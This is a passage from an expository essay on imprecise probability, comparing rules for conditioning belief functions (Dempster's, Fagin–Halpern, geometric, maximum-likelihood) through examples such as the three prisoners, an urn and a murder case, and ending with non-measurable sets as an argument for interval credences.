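White finds this absurd, because seeing a sentence you know nothing about should not make you give up your credence of 1/2 that a fair coin landed heads. He also argues from the principle of Reflection, proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984, which requires your current credences to match those you expect to have later. You know that you will have the interval from 0 to 1 after the toss, so it seems you should have it already, which would mean that you never regarded the coin as fair.

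### Reasons to put up with dilation

The most common reply is that intervals do not contain everything the person believes. After "*b*", *a*'s chance is x/(1 + x), and after "*c*" it is (1 − x)/(2 − x). If p is his chance after "*b*", then his chance after "*c*" would have been

(1 − 2p) / (2 − 3p).

When one of these chances is 0, the other is 1/2, and their average, weighted by the probabilities of the two answers, is always 1/3. Each compatible probability therefore satisfies Reflection. The conflict appears only when we treat the matching intervals after "*b*" and after "*c*" as the same opinion. In White's example, someone who gives X probability 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads if X lands on top and to 0.1 if not-X does. Someone who gives X probability 0.1 moves the opposite way. A committee that includes both people starts out agreeing about the coin and ends up divided, although no member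 has reasoned badly.

I find this convincing as an answer to White's argument from Reflection, which depends on the matching intervals. It is less helpful to the cousin offered the 30-cent ticket. Even if she keeps the entire set in mind, she still has to decide whether to buy, and under a rule based only on the worst case, she refuses after either name.

Another reply concerns the source of the precise number. Gong and Meng describe a trial in which a fair randomisation decides which of two patients, Oreta and Tang, receives treatment I and which receives treatment II. Suppose the better treatment always produces the greater improvement, but nobody knows which one it is. Before the assignment, Oreta has exactly a 1/2 chance of improving more than Tang. Once we learn that Tang has treatment I, whether Oreta improves more depends entirely on which treatment is better, so the interval runs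 from 0 to 1. The original 1/2 came from the randomisation, not from any knowledge about the treatments, so it no longer applies once we know the assignment. It is hard to call this result absurd, yet the interval widens as much as it does in White's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a narrow interval need not indicate a large amount of evidence.

Some of the strangeness may also come from the kind of statement being learned, rather than from sets of probabilities. Someone who learns that X is on top learns that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argue that people have poor intuitions about conditioning on such statements even when all the probabilities are exact. For instance, someone who is 90% sure of X should become 90% sure of heads, which many people would not guess. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this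 explains every case of dilation. The medical trial suggests that it does not, since learning who received which treatment is ordinary evidence.

How bad dilation is also depends on how we use the bounds. Gong and Meng point out that if an interval estimates some true probability, dilation is troubling, since we collect data to narrow the estimate. A sure loss then matters less, because statisticians are used to valid interval estimates that do not overlap. If the bounds are prices for bets, sure loss is intolerable, whereas dilation only means that the person declines more bets.

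A wide interval can still settle a decision. Suppose the jailer, having named *b*, offers *a* the chance to swap fates with *c*. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant may switch doors after the host opens a losing one. The Fagin–Halpern interval is 0 to 1/2 for *a* and 1/2 to 1 for *c*, so Gong and Meng recommend the swap without reservation. Prisoner *c* is more likely to survive than *a* for every value of x except 1, where their chances are equal. Dempster's rule gives an exact answer, 1/2 for each prisoner, but it is less useful here because it gives *a* no reason to swap.

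The most recent defence, Fischer's *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation* (2025), responds to White's argument and to Brett Topey's refinement of it. Degrees of belief are usually taken to be yesterday's, updated on whatever has happened since. Fischer proposes to define them instead as a function of all the evidence a person now has and a fundamental prior set of credences, without reference to what the person believed before. On this view, people who have and have not seen X land on top each have a belief about heads that fits their own evidence, and neither belief is a defective version of the other.

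This largely answers the complaint that learning has done harm, since the complaint relied on comparing two moments in one person's life. But a person who has not yet looked at the coin can still make the comparison in advance. The cousin knows what evidence she will have if she listens to the jailer and if she covers her ears, and she still prefers to cover them when tickets are on sale at 30 cents. Fischer's proposal seems to me to answer the charge of irrationality better than it solves the problem about the value of information.

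### Learning the same thing in two steps

Fagin–Halpern conditioning can depend on the order of updates when we keep only the belief function after each one. A small example has four outcomes, with mass 1/4 on {1}, 1/4 on {2} and 1/2 on {3, 4}. Every compatible probability gives outcomes 1 and 2 probability 1/4 each, so if we learn {1, 2} straight away, each ends up with exactly 1/2.

Now suppose we first learn {1, 2, 3}. A compatible probability gives outcome 3 some value t between 0 and 1/2, so the conditional probability of outcome 1 is

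(1/4) / (1/2 + t),

which ranges from 1/4 to 1/2. Outcome 2 has the same bounds, and outcome 3 has bounds of 0 and 1/2. The belief function with the new bounds has mass 1/4 on each of {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

Next we learn {1, 2} and apply Fagin–Halpern conditioning to this new belief function. The lower bound for outcome 1 is now

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

Its upper bound is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The two pieces of news together give the same information as {1, 2} alone, but taking them one at a time in this order has turned an exact 1/2 into an interval from 1/3 to 2/3. The opposite order avoids this problem, since {1, 2, 3} adds nothing once we have learnt {1, 2}.

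The first update loses the information that outcomes 1 and 2 are equally likely. They are equally likely under every original probability, and remain so after we condition on {1, 2, 3}. But the new belief function is also compatible with a distribution that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which we cannot get by conditioning any of the original probabilities. Conditioning this new distribution on {1, 2} gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3.

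Dempster's rule has no order effect. Learning {1, 2, 3} cuts {3, 4} down to {3}, and learning {1, 2} then removes {3}, which leaves equal masses on {1} and {2}. In general, cutting every focal set down to B and then to C gives the same sets as cutting it down to the overlap of B and C, and rescaling twice has the same effect as rescaling once at the end. The geometric rule has no order effect either, because a set that lies inside both B and C lies inside their overlap.

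We can also avoid the problem by keeping the set of all compatible probabilities and conditioning each of them at every step. The order of the evidence does not affect ordinary conditioning, so it does not affect the resulting set. Fischer's proposal has the same advantage if we condition the fundamental set on the total evidence each time. However, Fagin and Halpern observe that a belief function may be much easier to compute with than a whole set of probabilities, and they conclude that no single representation is best for every purpose.

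So the order effect is an objection to discarding information between updates, and it is no reason to prefer Dempster's rule if one is willing to keep the full set from one update to the next. But keeping the full set does not prevent dilation. It helps to explain why the interval for *a* widens, but the interval is just as wide.

### Every rule has a price

Dempster's rule, which risks sure loss, can also dilate, as Fagin–Halpern conditioning does. Gong and Meng show this with an invented election poll that asks people which of two candidates they support and which of two parties they identify with. Of those surveyed, 40% answer both questions, 20% give only a candidate, 20% give only a party, and 20% answer neither, with each group split evenly among the possible answers. Support for either candidate is then between 0.3 and 0.7. If we learn a voter's party, the resulting bounds are the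 same whichever party it is, by symmetry.

| Bounds on support for one candidate | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the party | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Dempster | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Fagin–Halpern | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Geometric | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The geometric rule contracts the interval here, so the bounds narrow whatever we learn. This should be as puzzling as dilation, because if every answer would exclude the values between 0.3 and 0.333, it is hard to see why we did not exclude them before asking. Gong and Meng prove that whenever learning the answer to a yes-or-no question dilates an event under Dempster's rule, it contracts the event under the geometric rule, and vice versa. Fagin–Halpern conditioning never contracts, by the same argument that shows it avoids sure loss.

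This safety has a drawback when there is little to start from. If an event has bounds of 0 and 1, Fagin–Halpern conditioning can never narrow them by learning an event with positive belief. The statistician Andrew Gelman's example of a boxer, a wrestler and a fair coin shows how Dempster's rule differs. Nobody has any idea who will win the fight, and a witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2, and would do the same if the witness had reported the opposite. Fagin–Halpern conditioning, in the version that ignores compatible probabilities under which the report has probability 0, leaves the boxer's bounds at 0 and 1 and widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to the same bounds.

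Gong and Meng think either answer could be right. If the witness only saw both events and noticed that the results matched, we have no reason to think the boxer's chances were even. If the witness knows that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chances are the same as the coin's. A detailed enough probability model would treat these as two different pieces of evidence, but the belief function can't distinguish them.

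*Statistical Science* published Gong and Meng's paper in 2021 with comments from several specialists. Gregory Wheeler thought it too pessimistic, since a well-developed theory of coherent lower bounds already existed, and he preferred the generalized Bayes rule. Chuanhai Liu and Ryan Martin wanted the choice of method to depend on whether its conclusions are reliable over repeated use. In their *Rejoinder*, Gong and Meng (2021) replied that a rule should provide more than coherence. They regard the inability to leave complete ignorance, however much data arrives, as a flaw no less serious than incoherence. They describe the paper as part of the "broken dream" of one of them, who had hoped for decades that Dempster's rule would be the natural generalisation of Bayes's.

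Walley found the same fact less troubling. He wrote that complete ignorance is a trivial state and that one should expect trivial conclusions from it. Someone who starts out close to ignorance can still learn from evidence. Suppose that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable under one hypothesis as under its only rival. If the first hypothesis starts with bounds of 0 and 1, they don't change, but if it starts with bounds of 0.01 and 0.99, the lower bound rises to about 0.91. The flaw is therefore avoidable in practice, but the person has to rule out the most extreme probabilities before seeing any data, and the final lower bound depends on which ones they rule out.

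In their comment, Thomas Augustin and Georg Schollmeyer suggested an adjustable rule that lies between Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. Gong and Meng welcomed it as a way out of complete ignorance, but accepted that it gives up the coherence Wheeler wanted to keep.

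## What the bounds are taken to mean, and which rule follows

Dempster's rule gives the father's guilt a belief of 0.9 in the family crime example, which seems right, and gives yellow a belief of 0.7 in the urn example, which seems rash, although the masses have the same structure in both. Examples like these did not end the dispute over conditioning, because people use belief functions for different purposes. Some take the lower and upper numbers as limits on an unknown probability. Others take the lower number as the strength of the evidence and do not think it bounds an unknown probability.

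### Generalised probability and evidence

In *Two views of belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1992) argue that many of the known problems come from confusing two uses of belief functions. A belief function can be a generalised probability (technically, an inner measure). It can also represent evidence, which they model as a function that turns the probability function describing a person's opinion before the evidence into the one describing it afterwards. In their view, it makes sense to update a generalised probability or to combine two pieces of evidence, but it is a mistake to combine generalised probabilities.

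Fagin–Halpern conditioning follows almost immediately if the bounds are read as limits on an unknown probability. One of the probabilities compatible with the bounds is correct, but nobody knows which, and each has its own conditional probability. The rule takes the lowest and highest of these conditional probabilities as the new bounds, so the correct one must lie within them.

Betting prices lead to the same rule. Suppose a ticket, sold before the draw, pays a dollar if the ball is yellow and refunds its price if the ball is blue. If the urn holds no yellow balls, the ticket never pays the dollar, and the buyer loses money on average at any positive price. The highest price that avoids an average loss under every compatible probability is therefore 0, which matches the Fagin–Halpern lower bound. A buyer who followed Dempster's rule and paid 70 cents would lose 21 cents on average with such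 an urn, because 30% of the time the ball is red and the buyer gets nothing back.

The main objection is that the interval can be too wide to use. In the family crime, it is also unclear what the unknown probability would be, because no chance process chose between the father and the mother, whereas the urn contains a definite number of yellow balls. Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, calls it rather controversial to read a belief function as a set of probabilities, although every belief function determines such a set.

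### Dempster's rule of combination

If belief functions represent evidence, the central operation is Dempster's rule of combination. Suppose two independent sources give mass functions m₁ and m₂ on the same finite space. The combined mass of a non-empty set A is

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) m₂(C) over all B and C with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − K),

where K is the sum of m₁(B) m₂(C) over all B and C that do not overlap. The rule has no answer if K = 1, when the sources contradict each other completely.

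In the murder case, the short-sighted witness's testimony assigns 0.8 to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to the set of all three suspects. Suppose that a second witness, who has never met the first, names Mary, and that this witness is reliable with probability 0.6 and otherwise uninformative.

| First witness | Second witness: Mary (0.6) | Second witness: all three (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Peter or John (0.8) | no overlap, 0.48 | Peter or John, 0.32 |
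| All three (0.2) | Mary, 0.12 | all three, 0.08 |

The 0.48 is the probability that both witnesses are reliable, which is impossible because they contradict each other. Dividing the other products by the remaining 0.52 gives masses of about 0.62 on {Peter, John}, 0.23 on {Mary} and 0.15 on all three.

Now suppose the second source puts all its mass on B, meaning that the answer certainly lies in B. The mass of each focal set of the first source then goes to the part of that set inside B. We drop the sets that have no such part and rescale the rest, which is Dempster's conditioning. In his 1976 book, Shafer derived his conditioning formulas from the combination rule. *Correct Proof of Shafer's Belief Conditioning Formulas* (Dezert, Tchamova and Han, 2018) identifies a mistake in his proof of the formula for belief and gives a correct proof, so the formula still holds.

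Combination can also update a prior opinion with evidence. If m₁ is an ordinary probability function, its focal sets are single outcomes, and intersecting one with another set gives that outcome if the other set contains it and the empty set otherwise. The rule therefore multiplies each outcome's prior probability by its plausibility under the evidence, then rescales. An investigator who starts with 1/3 for each suspect and hears only the short-sighted witness multiplies these priors by 1, 1 and 0.2, which leaves Mary with 1/11 after rescaling.

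This has the form of Bayes's theorem, with plausibility in place of the likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis). Plausibility and likelihood are equal if a drunk witness would say "a man" whatever had happened. If a drunk witness says "a man" or "a woman" at random, the likelihood is 0.9 for each of the two men and 0.1 for Mary, and Bayes's theorem gives Mary a probability of 1/19.

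We can describe the three prisoners problem in the same way. If we encode the jailer's answer by putting all the mass on "*a* or *c* lives", both prisoners get plausibility 1. But the jailer is certain to name *b* only if *c* lives. If *a* lives, he has a choice, and the right multiplier is x, the unknown chance that he names *b*. The probability that *a* lives is then x/(1 + x), as before. So the mistake lies in how we encoded the jailer's answer, and correcting it still leaves x unknown.

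Kerkvliet and Meester object to the combination rule itself, and in particular to the idea of independent evidence about a single question. Suppose past tosses show that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a study of its shape leads to the same figure. The rule gives heads

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 9/13,

or about 0.69. Tails falls to 0.31, although both investigations supported 0.4. Kerkvliet and Meester point out that the calculation would be correct for two separate coins, tossed independently, if we learnt that they had landed the same way up.

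The example shows that the rule should not be used to combine two estimates of one chance, but it can suit testimony. Suppose a fair coin has already landed, and two independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, both report heads. Bayes's theorem then gives heads a probability of 9/13, the same as the rule does. The second report should strengthen belief in heads, whereas a second estimate of a chance that matches the first should leave the estimate unchanged. The masses are the same in both cases, so the person applying the rule has to know whether they represent estimates of a chance or reports of an outcome.

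The rule is also symmetric, which Dubois and Prade consider unsuitable for updating. *Bridging Jeffrey's Rule, AGM Revision and Dempster Conditioning* likewise distinguishes combination, which treats pieces of evidence as equals, from revision, which gives priority to what is new. Dubois and Prade propose instead to condition the old masses on each focal set of the new source and average the results, weighted by the new masses. This extends a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for probabilities when the new information is uncertain.

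In the murder case, conditioning the first witness's masses on {Mary}, which has weight 0.6, puts all the mass on Mary. Conditioning on all three suspects, which has weight 0.4, changes nothing. Mary therefore receives 0.6 instead of 0.23. That would be reasonable if the second report superseded the first, but speaking later doesn't make a witness more trustworthy, so a rule that treats these two witnesses symmetrically seems right.

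### The transferable belief model

Halpern and Fagin's account of evidence requires a probability function that the evidence updates. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets dropped that requirement too. In his transferable belief model, mass is a portion of a person's belief, and the bounds need not enclose a probability.

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, gives the example of a witness with reliability 0.7 who says that a killer was male. Someone who had thought the sexes equally likely would calculate

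0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Smets accepts only the 0.7, which the testimony justifies. The other 0.15 would matter if a random process had selected the murderer from a population that was half male, but no such selection happened. If Phil and Tom are the only male suspects, the 0.7 is assigned to {Phil, Tom}. When we learn that Phil is innocent, the 0.7 transfers to Tom, because the testimony that supported "Phil or Tom" now supports "Tom". This transfer is Dempster's conditioning, and it requires no opinion about how likely Phil was compared with Tom.

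An argument shows how this notion of belief differs from probability. Three slips of paper, A, B and C, each bear a proposition, and you know only that exactly one is true. By symmetry, you believe each to the same degree α. Smets adds that you have no reason to believe "the true one is on A or B" more than "the true one is on C", so your belief in "A or B" is also α. By the two-event inequality, it must be at least 2α, so α must be 0. A Bayesian would reject the added step, since "A or B" covers two of the three slips. The step is plausible only if belief measures support from evidence, and there is none here.

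Smets also treats conflict differently. He does not have to rescale after combining sources, so in the murder case the 0.48 can stay on the empty set as a measure of how far the two witnesses contradict each other.

Levi had objected that there is no justification for Dempster's conditioning to leave the probabilities of the sources unchanged. Smets concedes that the objection succeeds against anyone who assumes a probability for every question, but replies that anyone who assumes one is already claiming to have information. He thinks people who do believe in an unknown probability should use the rule that conditions every compatible probability. He criticises writers who introduce belief and plausibility as limits on a probability and then apply Dempster's rule without explaining why.

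His advice gives different rules for the two opening cases. The urn has a definite composition, so Fagin–Halpern conditioning applies. In the family crime, someone who denies that the father's guilt has any definite chance can transfer the 0.9 to him.

People also have to act on their beliefs, so Smets adds a second level, which he calls pignistic, after the Latin *pignus*, a wager. To bet, a person converts the belief function into a probability function by dividing each focal set's mass equally among its members. For the urn, this gives blue and yellow 0.35 each, as the principle of indifference does. The person uses these numbers as betting odds and does not regard them as beliefs.

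This does not remove the sure loss in the three prisoners problem. The betting probability that *a* lives still rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after either answer, so a cousin who bets at these odds can buy the same two tickets at a loss. She could protect herself by planning both purchases before the jailer speaks, but then the odds she accepts at each stage would no longer depend only on her current beliefs.

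### Focusing and revision

In 1991 Dubois and Prade suggested that the right rule depends on the question. Smets (2013), in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions*, retells their two dice examples. In the first, someone has rolled a die, and a reliable witness reports an even number. We revise our probability of a six because we have new information. In the second, someone has rolled a hundred dice, and we ask what proportion of those showing even numbers show a six. Here we only narrow our attention to a subclass, without learning anything new, which Dubois and Prade call focusing. Ordinary probability theory uses the same formula for both, which may explain why the difference attracted little interest.

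With belief functions, the two tasks can have different answers. For the urn, focusing means finding the fraction of the non-blue balls that are red. With 30 red balls and between 0 and 70 yellow ones, this fraction is between 0.3 and 1, as in Fagin–Halpern conditioning. Suppose instead that we revise our knowledge of the urn because we learn that it contains no blue balls. All 70 unknown balls must then be yellow, so the probability of red is exactly 0.3, as Dempster's rule gives.

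In *Conditioning in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Dubois and Denœux (2012) likewise use Dempster's conditioning for revision and the bounds over conditional probabilities for prediction. In prediction, we apply general knowledge to a particular case, given an observation about it.

The distinction is clear when there is a population to focus on, but a single event can be harder to classify. The witness's report about one die counts as revision. A report that one ball is not blue looks similar, but it doesn't change what we know about the urn's contents, so it seems to call for prediction. The choice depends on whether the masses describe a population or the evidence about one event. In the family crime they describe evidence about one event, and Smets and Levi disagree about whether such evidence implies an unknown probability.

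Dubois and Prade also argue from the axiom that the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degree of A given B and the degree of B. Under further mild conditions, the degree of "A and B" must be the product of the other two, up to a change of scale. This gives Dempster's rule if the degrees are plausibilities and the geometric rule if they are beliefs. Fagin–Halpern conditioning satisfies neither version. For example, the lower bounds of "red" given "not blue" and of "not blue" are both 0.3, so their product is 0.09. But "red and not blue" is the same event as "red", which has a lower bound of 0.3.

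Someone who reads the bounds as limits on a probability has little reason to accept this axiom. Each compatible probability obeys the multiplication rule, but the two factors may reach their lowest values under different probabilities. The axiom therefore supports Dempster's rule only for someone who already treats belief or plausibility as a quantity in its own right.

Smets also finds a use for the geometric rule. Suppose several hypotheses about a source each have a probability, and each proves certain statements. If we learn that B is true, each hypothesis now proves the conjunction of B and whatever it proved before, and the new probabilities of proof follow Dempster's rule. If we instead consider only the hypotheses that prove B by themselves, the probability that they also prove A is Bel(A ∩ B)/Bel(B), which is the geometric rule.

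In the urn, the hypothesis "one of the 30" proves that the ball is not blue, but "one of the 70" does not. If we know that the ball's group proves it is not blue, the ball must be red. The geometric rule's answer is therefore correct for this question about the source, although it seemed absurd as a response to hearing "not blue".

### Conditioning without combination

Kerkvliet and Meester reject Dempster's rule of combination but keep his conditioning, which they derive without that rule. They illustrate what they hope to gain with a forensic example in which one of two people, A and B, committed a crime. A DNA characteristic occurs in a fraction p of the population, and we learn that both the culprit and A have it. If B lacks the characteristic, A must be guilty. If B has it too, the match does not distinguish them. Their calculation gives A's guilt a belief of 1 − p and a plausibility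 of 1.

A Bayesian who began with equal probabilities for A and B would get 1/(1 + p). The two answers are 0.99 and about 0.9901 when p is 1%, but 0.5 and 0.67 when p is 50%. Fagin–Halpern conditioning, applied to the same masses, gives the bounds 0 and 1 however rare the characteristic is, because the compatible probabilities include one on which B was certainly guilty from the start. It seems wrong that a rare match should provide no evidence, so this example strongly supports Dempster's conditioning.

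The belief of 1 − p is still open to Levi's objection, because it leaves the probability that B has the characteristic at p after the match. The culprit is known to have the characteristic, so B must have it if B is guilty. A Bayesian reaches 1 − p by starting with a probability of (1 − p)/(2 − p) for A's guilt, which is just under 1/2 when p is small. If p is 1%, the belief is 0.99, but a Bayesian who initially gave A's guilt a probability of 1% would end at about 1/2. Kerkvliet and Meester would answer that nobody should assign either prior without evidence, but 0.99 is still not a lower limit on what Bayesians with different priors would conclude.

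Their reply to Pearl has a similar weakness. A fair coin sets x to 0 or 1, and an unknown process sets y to 0 or 1. They give the claim that x equals y a belief of 0, since the process might always make y the opposite of x. Once we learn y, the belief becomes 1/2, whichever value y has. They explain that only a fair coin toss then remains uncertain. But if y is always the opposite of x, learning that y is 0 shows that x is 1, and the numbers still differ. The belief of 1/2 therefore excludes the possibility that justified the belief of 0, although learning y gave us no evidence against it.

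Kerkvliet and Meester also relate belief to frequency by proving a law of large numbers, under which Bel(A) is the greatest lower bound we can give for the relative frequency of A in a long run of independent repetitions. This guarantee covers the run as a whole, but a conditional belief in A given B may exceed the relative frequency of A among the repetitions in which B occurs. For example, if the unknown balls in the urn are all blue, yellow never appears among the non-blue draws, although Dempster's rule gives it a conditional belief of 0.7.

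### Selected data and altered data

*What Does a Belief Function Believe In?* (Matuszewski and Kłopotek, 2018) examines what Dempster's conditioning does to data. Suppose each ball in the urn has a written record, and 30 records read "red" while 70 read "blue or yellow". To condition on "not blue" in the ordinary way, a statistician would keep only the balls that are not blue, but the 70 incomplete records do not show which balls are blue. Dempster's rule corresponds to keeping all 70 records and changing each to "yellow".

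If some of those balls are blue, the change makes their true records false. Matuszewski and Kłopotek conclude that the conditional belief function describes data that someone has altered, whereas a conditional probability describes a selected subsample. This is a serious objection to using the rule for frequencies, but it has less force against Smets, who does not claim that the 0.7 transferred to Tom is a proportion.

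The alteration would be harmless if a record listed all the values an object has, such as the languages a person speaks, because conditioning would then only mean ignoring some of them. But people also use focal sets to represent statements such as "if P then Q". The possible cases of such a statement exclude one another, so an object cannot have all the values in the set.

Their own solution is to have a record list the values for which a measurement procedure gave a positive result. The 70 balls would test positive for both blue and yellow. After conditioning, the experimenter follows a label on each ball and does not run the blue test, so "positive for yellow only" is an accurate record of the tests that remain. This makes the rule consistent with data, but the resulting 0.7 concerns test results and no longer measures how many of the balls are yellow.

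### Keeping the probabilities that made the news most likely

Dempster's conditioning is also called maximum-likelihood updating because it is equivalent to keeping only the compatible probabilities that gave B its highest value and conditioning those on B. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) gave axioms both for updating non-additive probabilities, which include belief functions, and for maximum-likelihood updating of a set of probabilities. The two approaches give the same rule for decision makers whom both theories can describe, and for belief functions that rule is Dempster's.

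Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core*, have a short proof. Every compatible probability P comes from dividing the mass of each focal set T among its members. Let q(T) be the share of T's mass that goes to members inside B. Then

P(B) = sum of m(T) q(T) over all T ≤ sum of m(T) over all T that overlap B = Pl(B).

The inequality holds because q(T) is 0 when T does not overlap B and is at most 1 otherwise. The two sides are equal exactly when every focal set that overlaps B gives all its mass to members inside B. The compatible probabilities that meet this condition are the ones that make B most likely.

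When one of them is conditioned on B, focal sets that do not overlap B contribute nothing, and every other focal set T contributes m(T)/Pl(B), divided among the members of T ∩ B. Dempster's conditioning moves the same mass from T to T ∩ B, so the result is a probability function compatible with his conditional belief function. Every way of dividing the new masses arises like this. The two methods therefore give the same set of probability functions, which is stronger than giving the same bounds.

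For the urn, let a be the probability of blue. "Not blue" has probability 1 − a, which is highest when a = 0. Only one compatible probability has a = 0, and it puts 0.3 on red and 0.7 on yellow. Conditioning it on "not blue" leaves these values unchanged, and Dempster's rule gives the same ones.

Maximum likelihood is a standard method of estimation in statistics, but here it discards alternatives on very little evidence. After a single draw of "not blue", the rule excludes an urn with one blue ball, which gives that result a probability of 0.99, because an urn with no blue balls gives it a probability of 1. Even an urn with 35 blue balls gives it a probability of 0.65. A Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the values of a from 0 to 0.7 would raise the probability of red from 0.3 to about 0.46.

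Kerkvliet and Meester prove a version of the equivalence for the lower bounds. They conclude that anyone who uses Dempster's conditioning cannot think of the compatible probabilities as a set that contains the true one, since the rule might discard the true one. For someone like Smets, who recognises no true probability, the equivalence is a mathematical fact without this consequence.

Axioms do not settle the choice, because Fagin–Halpern conditioning has its own, which *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* presents alongside Gilboa and Schmeidler's. A comparison of tickets helps to show what is at stake. Consider a cautious buyer who values every ticket by its lowest expected payment, and a ticket that pays a dollar if A and B both happen and nothing if B happens without A. The rules correspond to different terms for the case in which B fails:

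- If the ticket refunds its price, the most the buyer will pay is the Fagin–Halpern lower bound for A given B.
- If it pays a dollar, it is a ticket on "A or not-B". Dempster's lower bound is the amount by which its value exceeds that of a ticket on "not-B", divided by the largest possible excess.
- If it pays nothing, it is a ticket on "A and B". Its value divided by that of a ticket on B is the geometric lower bound.

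Let A be "yellow" and B be "not blue". A ticket that pays a dollar on yellow or blue is worth at least 70 cents, because it wins on any of the 70 yellow or blue balls. A ticket on blue alone has a lowest value of 0, so Dempster's rule assigns the whole 0.7 to yellow. The combined ticket protects the buyer because fewer yellow balls means more blue ones. If the ticket instead refunds its price on blue, the buyer loses that protection and the lower bound for yellow is 0.

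Economists have also proposed rules between these positions. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2020) proposes shrinking the set of probabilities part of the way towards the members that made the event most likely, then conditioning all that remain. The amount of shrinkage represents how willing the person is to discard probabilities because of their likelihood. With no shrinkage, the rule conditions every probability, and with full shrinkage it is maximum-likelihood updating. In the urn, shrinking halfway limits a to between 0 and 0.35, so red has bounds of 0.3 and about 0.46 after "not blue". This avoids Dempster's abrupt choice of a = 0, but someone has to decide how far to shrink the set, and nothing in the urn determines the amount.

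*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* applies a similar idea to a person who starts with one benchmark probability function and a set of plausible alternatives. On receiving news, the person replaces the benchmark with a plausible alternative that made the news most likely, then applies Bayes's rule. If the benchmark gave blue 0.35 and the plausible values ran from 0.2 to 0.5, hearing "not blue" would change the benchmark value for blue to 0.2, and Bayes's rule would then give red 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The paper offers this partly as a description of how people behave, since the model accommodates most of the commonly observed biases in reasoning about probability, but accommodating those biases would not show that a rational person should update this way.

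## Whether sets that defeat symmetric probability should get interval credences

The fair spinner's probabilities have gaps because rotating a set of points on its wheel must leave the set's probability unchanged. More information could not fill these gaps, though it could fill those in the urn's probabilities. Some philosophers conclude that when symmetry leaves an event without a probability, a rational person may have an imprecise credence in it, which is a degree of belief given by a lower and an upper number instead of one number.

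### The Vitali set

Let us measure positions on the wheel in turns, so that each point is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Giuseppe Vitali's construction of 1905 goes as follows:

1. Sort the points into groups. Two points belong to the same group if a rotation by a rational fraction of a turn, such as 1/3 or 5/8, takes one to the other.
2. Pick one point from each group, and let V be the set of points picked. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a set exists but gives no rule for picking the points.
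3. For each rational number q from 0 up to, but not including, 1, let V + q be the set V rotated by q of a turn.

Every point x on the wheel belongs to exactly one of these copies of V, because its group has a single picked point and only one rotation of less than a full turn, which is rational, takes that point to x.

Suppose V has probability p. By rotational symmetry, every copy has probability p too. The rational numbers form an infinite sequence, so countable additivity applies to the copies, and their probabilities must add up to the probability of the whole wheel:

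1 = p + p + p + …

The right side is 0 if p is 0 and infinite if p is positive, so V cannot have a probability.

Finite additivity is not enough for this argument. It implies that p is 0, since any n copies have total probability np, which cannot exceed 1, but it allows infinitely many events of probability 0 to have a union of probability 1. Li notes that a finitely additive probability can assign a value to every set of points on the wheel and keep that value unchanged under all rotations. De Finetti and others have disputed countable additivity, so the spinner alone does not show that anyone must accept gaps.

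The inner measure of V is 0, because any measurable event inside V has infinitely many rotated copies that do not overlap and all have the same probability, which must therefore be 0. The outer measure is positive, since otherwise the two bounds would agree and V would have probability 0. Its value depends on which points we pick. Each group has members in every arc, however short, so we could pick all the points of V from one hundredth of the wheel, which would make its outer measure at most 0.01. Other choices give values up to 1, as Dorr (2023) points out in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*

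### Dividing a sphere into four sets

Rotating a set can turn it into a part of itself. For example, rotating the points on a circle that lie 1, 2, 3, … radians from a starting point by one radian gives the points at 2, 3, 4, … radians, which is the original set without its first point. The two sets can still have equal probability, because each is a sequence of single points and has probability 0.

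The sphere has examples that do cause harm. Goodsell and Nebel (2024), in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, describe a particle emitter at the centre of a hollow sphere, which fires one particle in a random direction. In 1947 Raphael Robinson proved that the surface of a sphere divides into four sets A, B, C and D that do not overlap, such that

- some rotation takes B to B ∪ C ∪ D, and
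- some rotation takes C to A ∪ B ∪ C.

If all four sets have probabilities and rotations leave these unchanged, then

P(B) = P(B) + P(C) + P(D),

so C and D have probability 0. Similarly,

P(C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C),

so A and B have probability 0. But the four probabilities must sum to 1. The argument never adds more than four numbers, so giving up countable additivity is no help.

A and a rotated B together cover the entire sphere, and so do D and a rotated C, so the parts of one sphere can form two. The Banach–Tarski theorem of 1924 is the corresponding result for solid balls. A ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that rigid motions rearrange into two balls of the original size.

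A, B, C and D each have inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. Rotations do not change inner measure, and the inner measure of a union of non-overlapping sets is at least the sum of their inner measures. So the equations above, with inner measures in place of probabilities and "at least" in place of "equals", give all four sets inner measure 0. The complement of A, B ∪ C ∪ D, is a rotation of B, so it also has inner measure 0, which gives A outer measure 1. The complement has outer measure 1 because A has inner measure 0, so B has outer measure 1 too. The same argument, with D in place of A and C in place of B, gives C and D outer measure 1.

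### An interval instead of no probability

Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne (2022), in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, use such sets to argue for imprecise credences. They argue that no single number can be V's probability, so V must have either an interval or no probability at all, and that an interval is much better. They propose the interval from the set's inner measure to its outer measure, which exists for every set and stays the same when the set is rotated.

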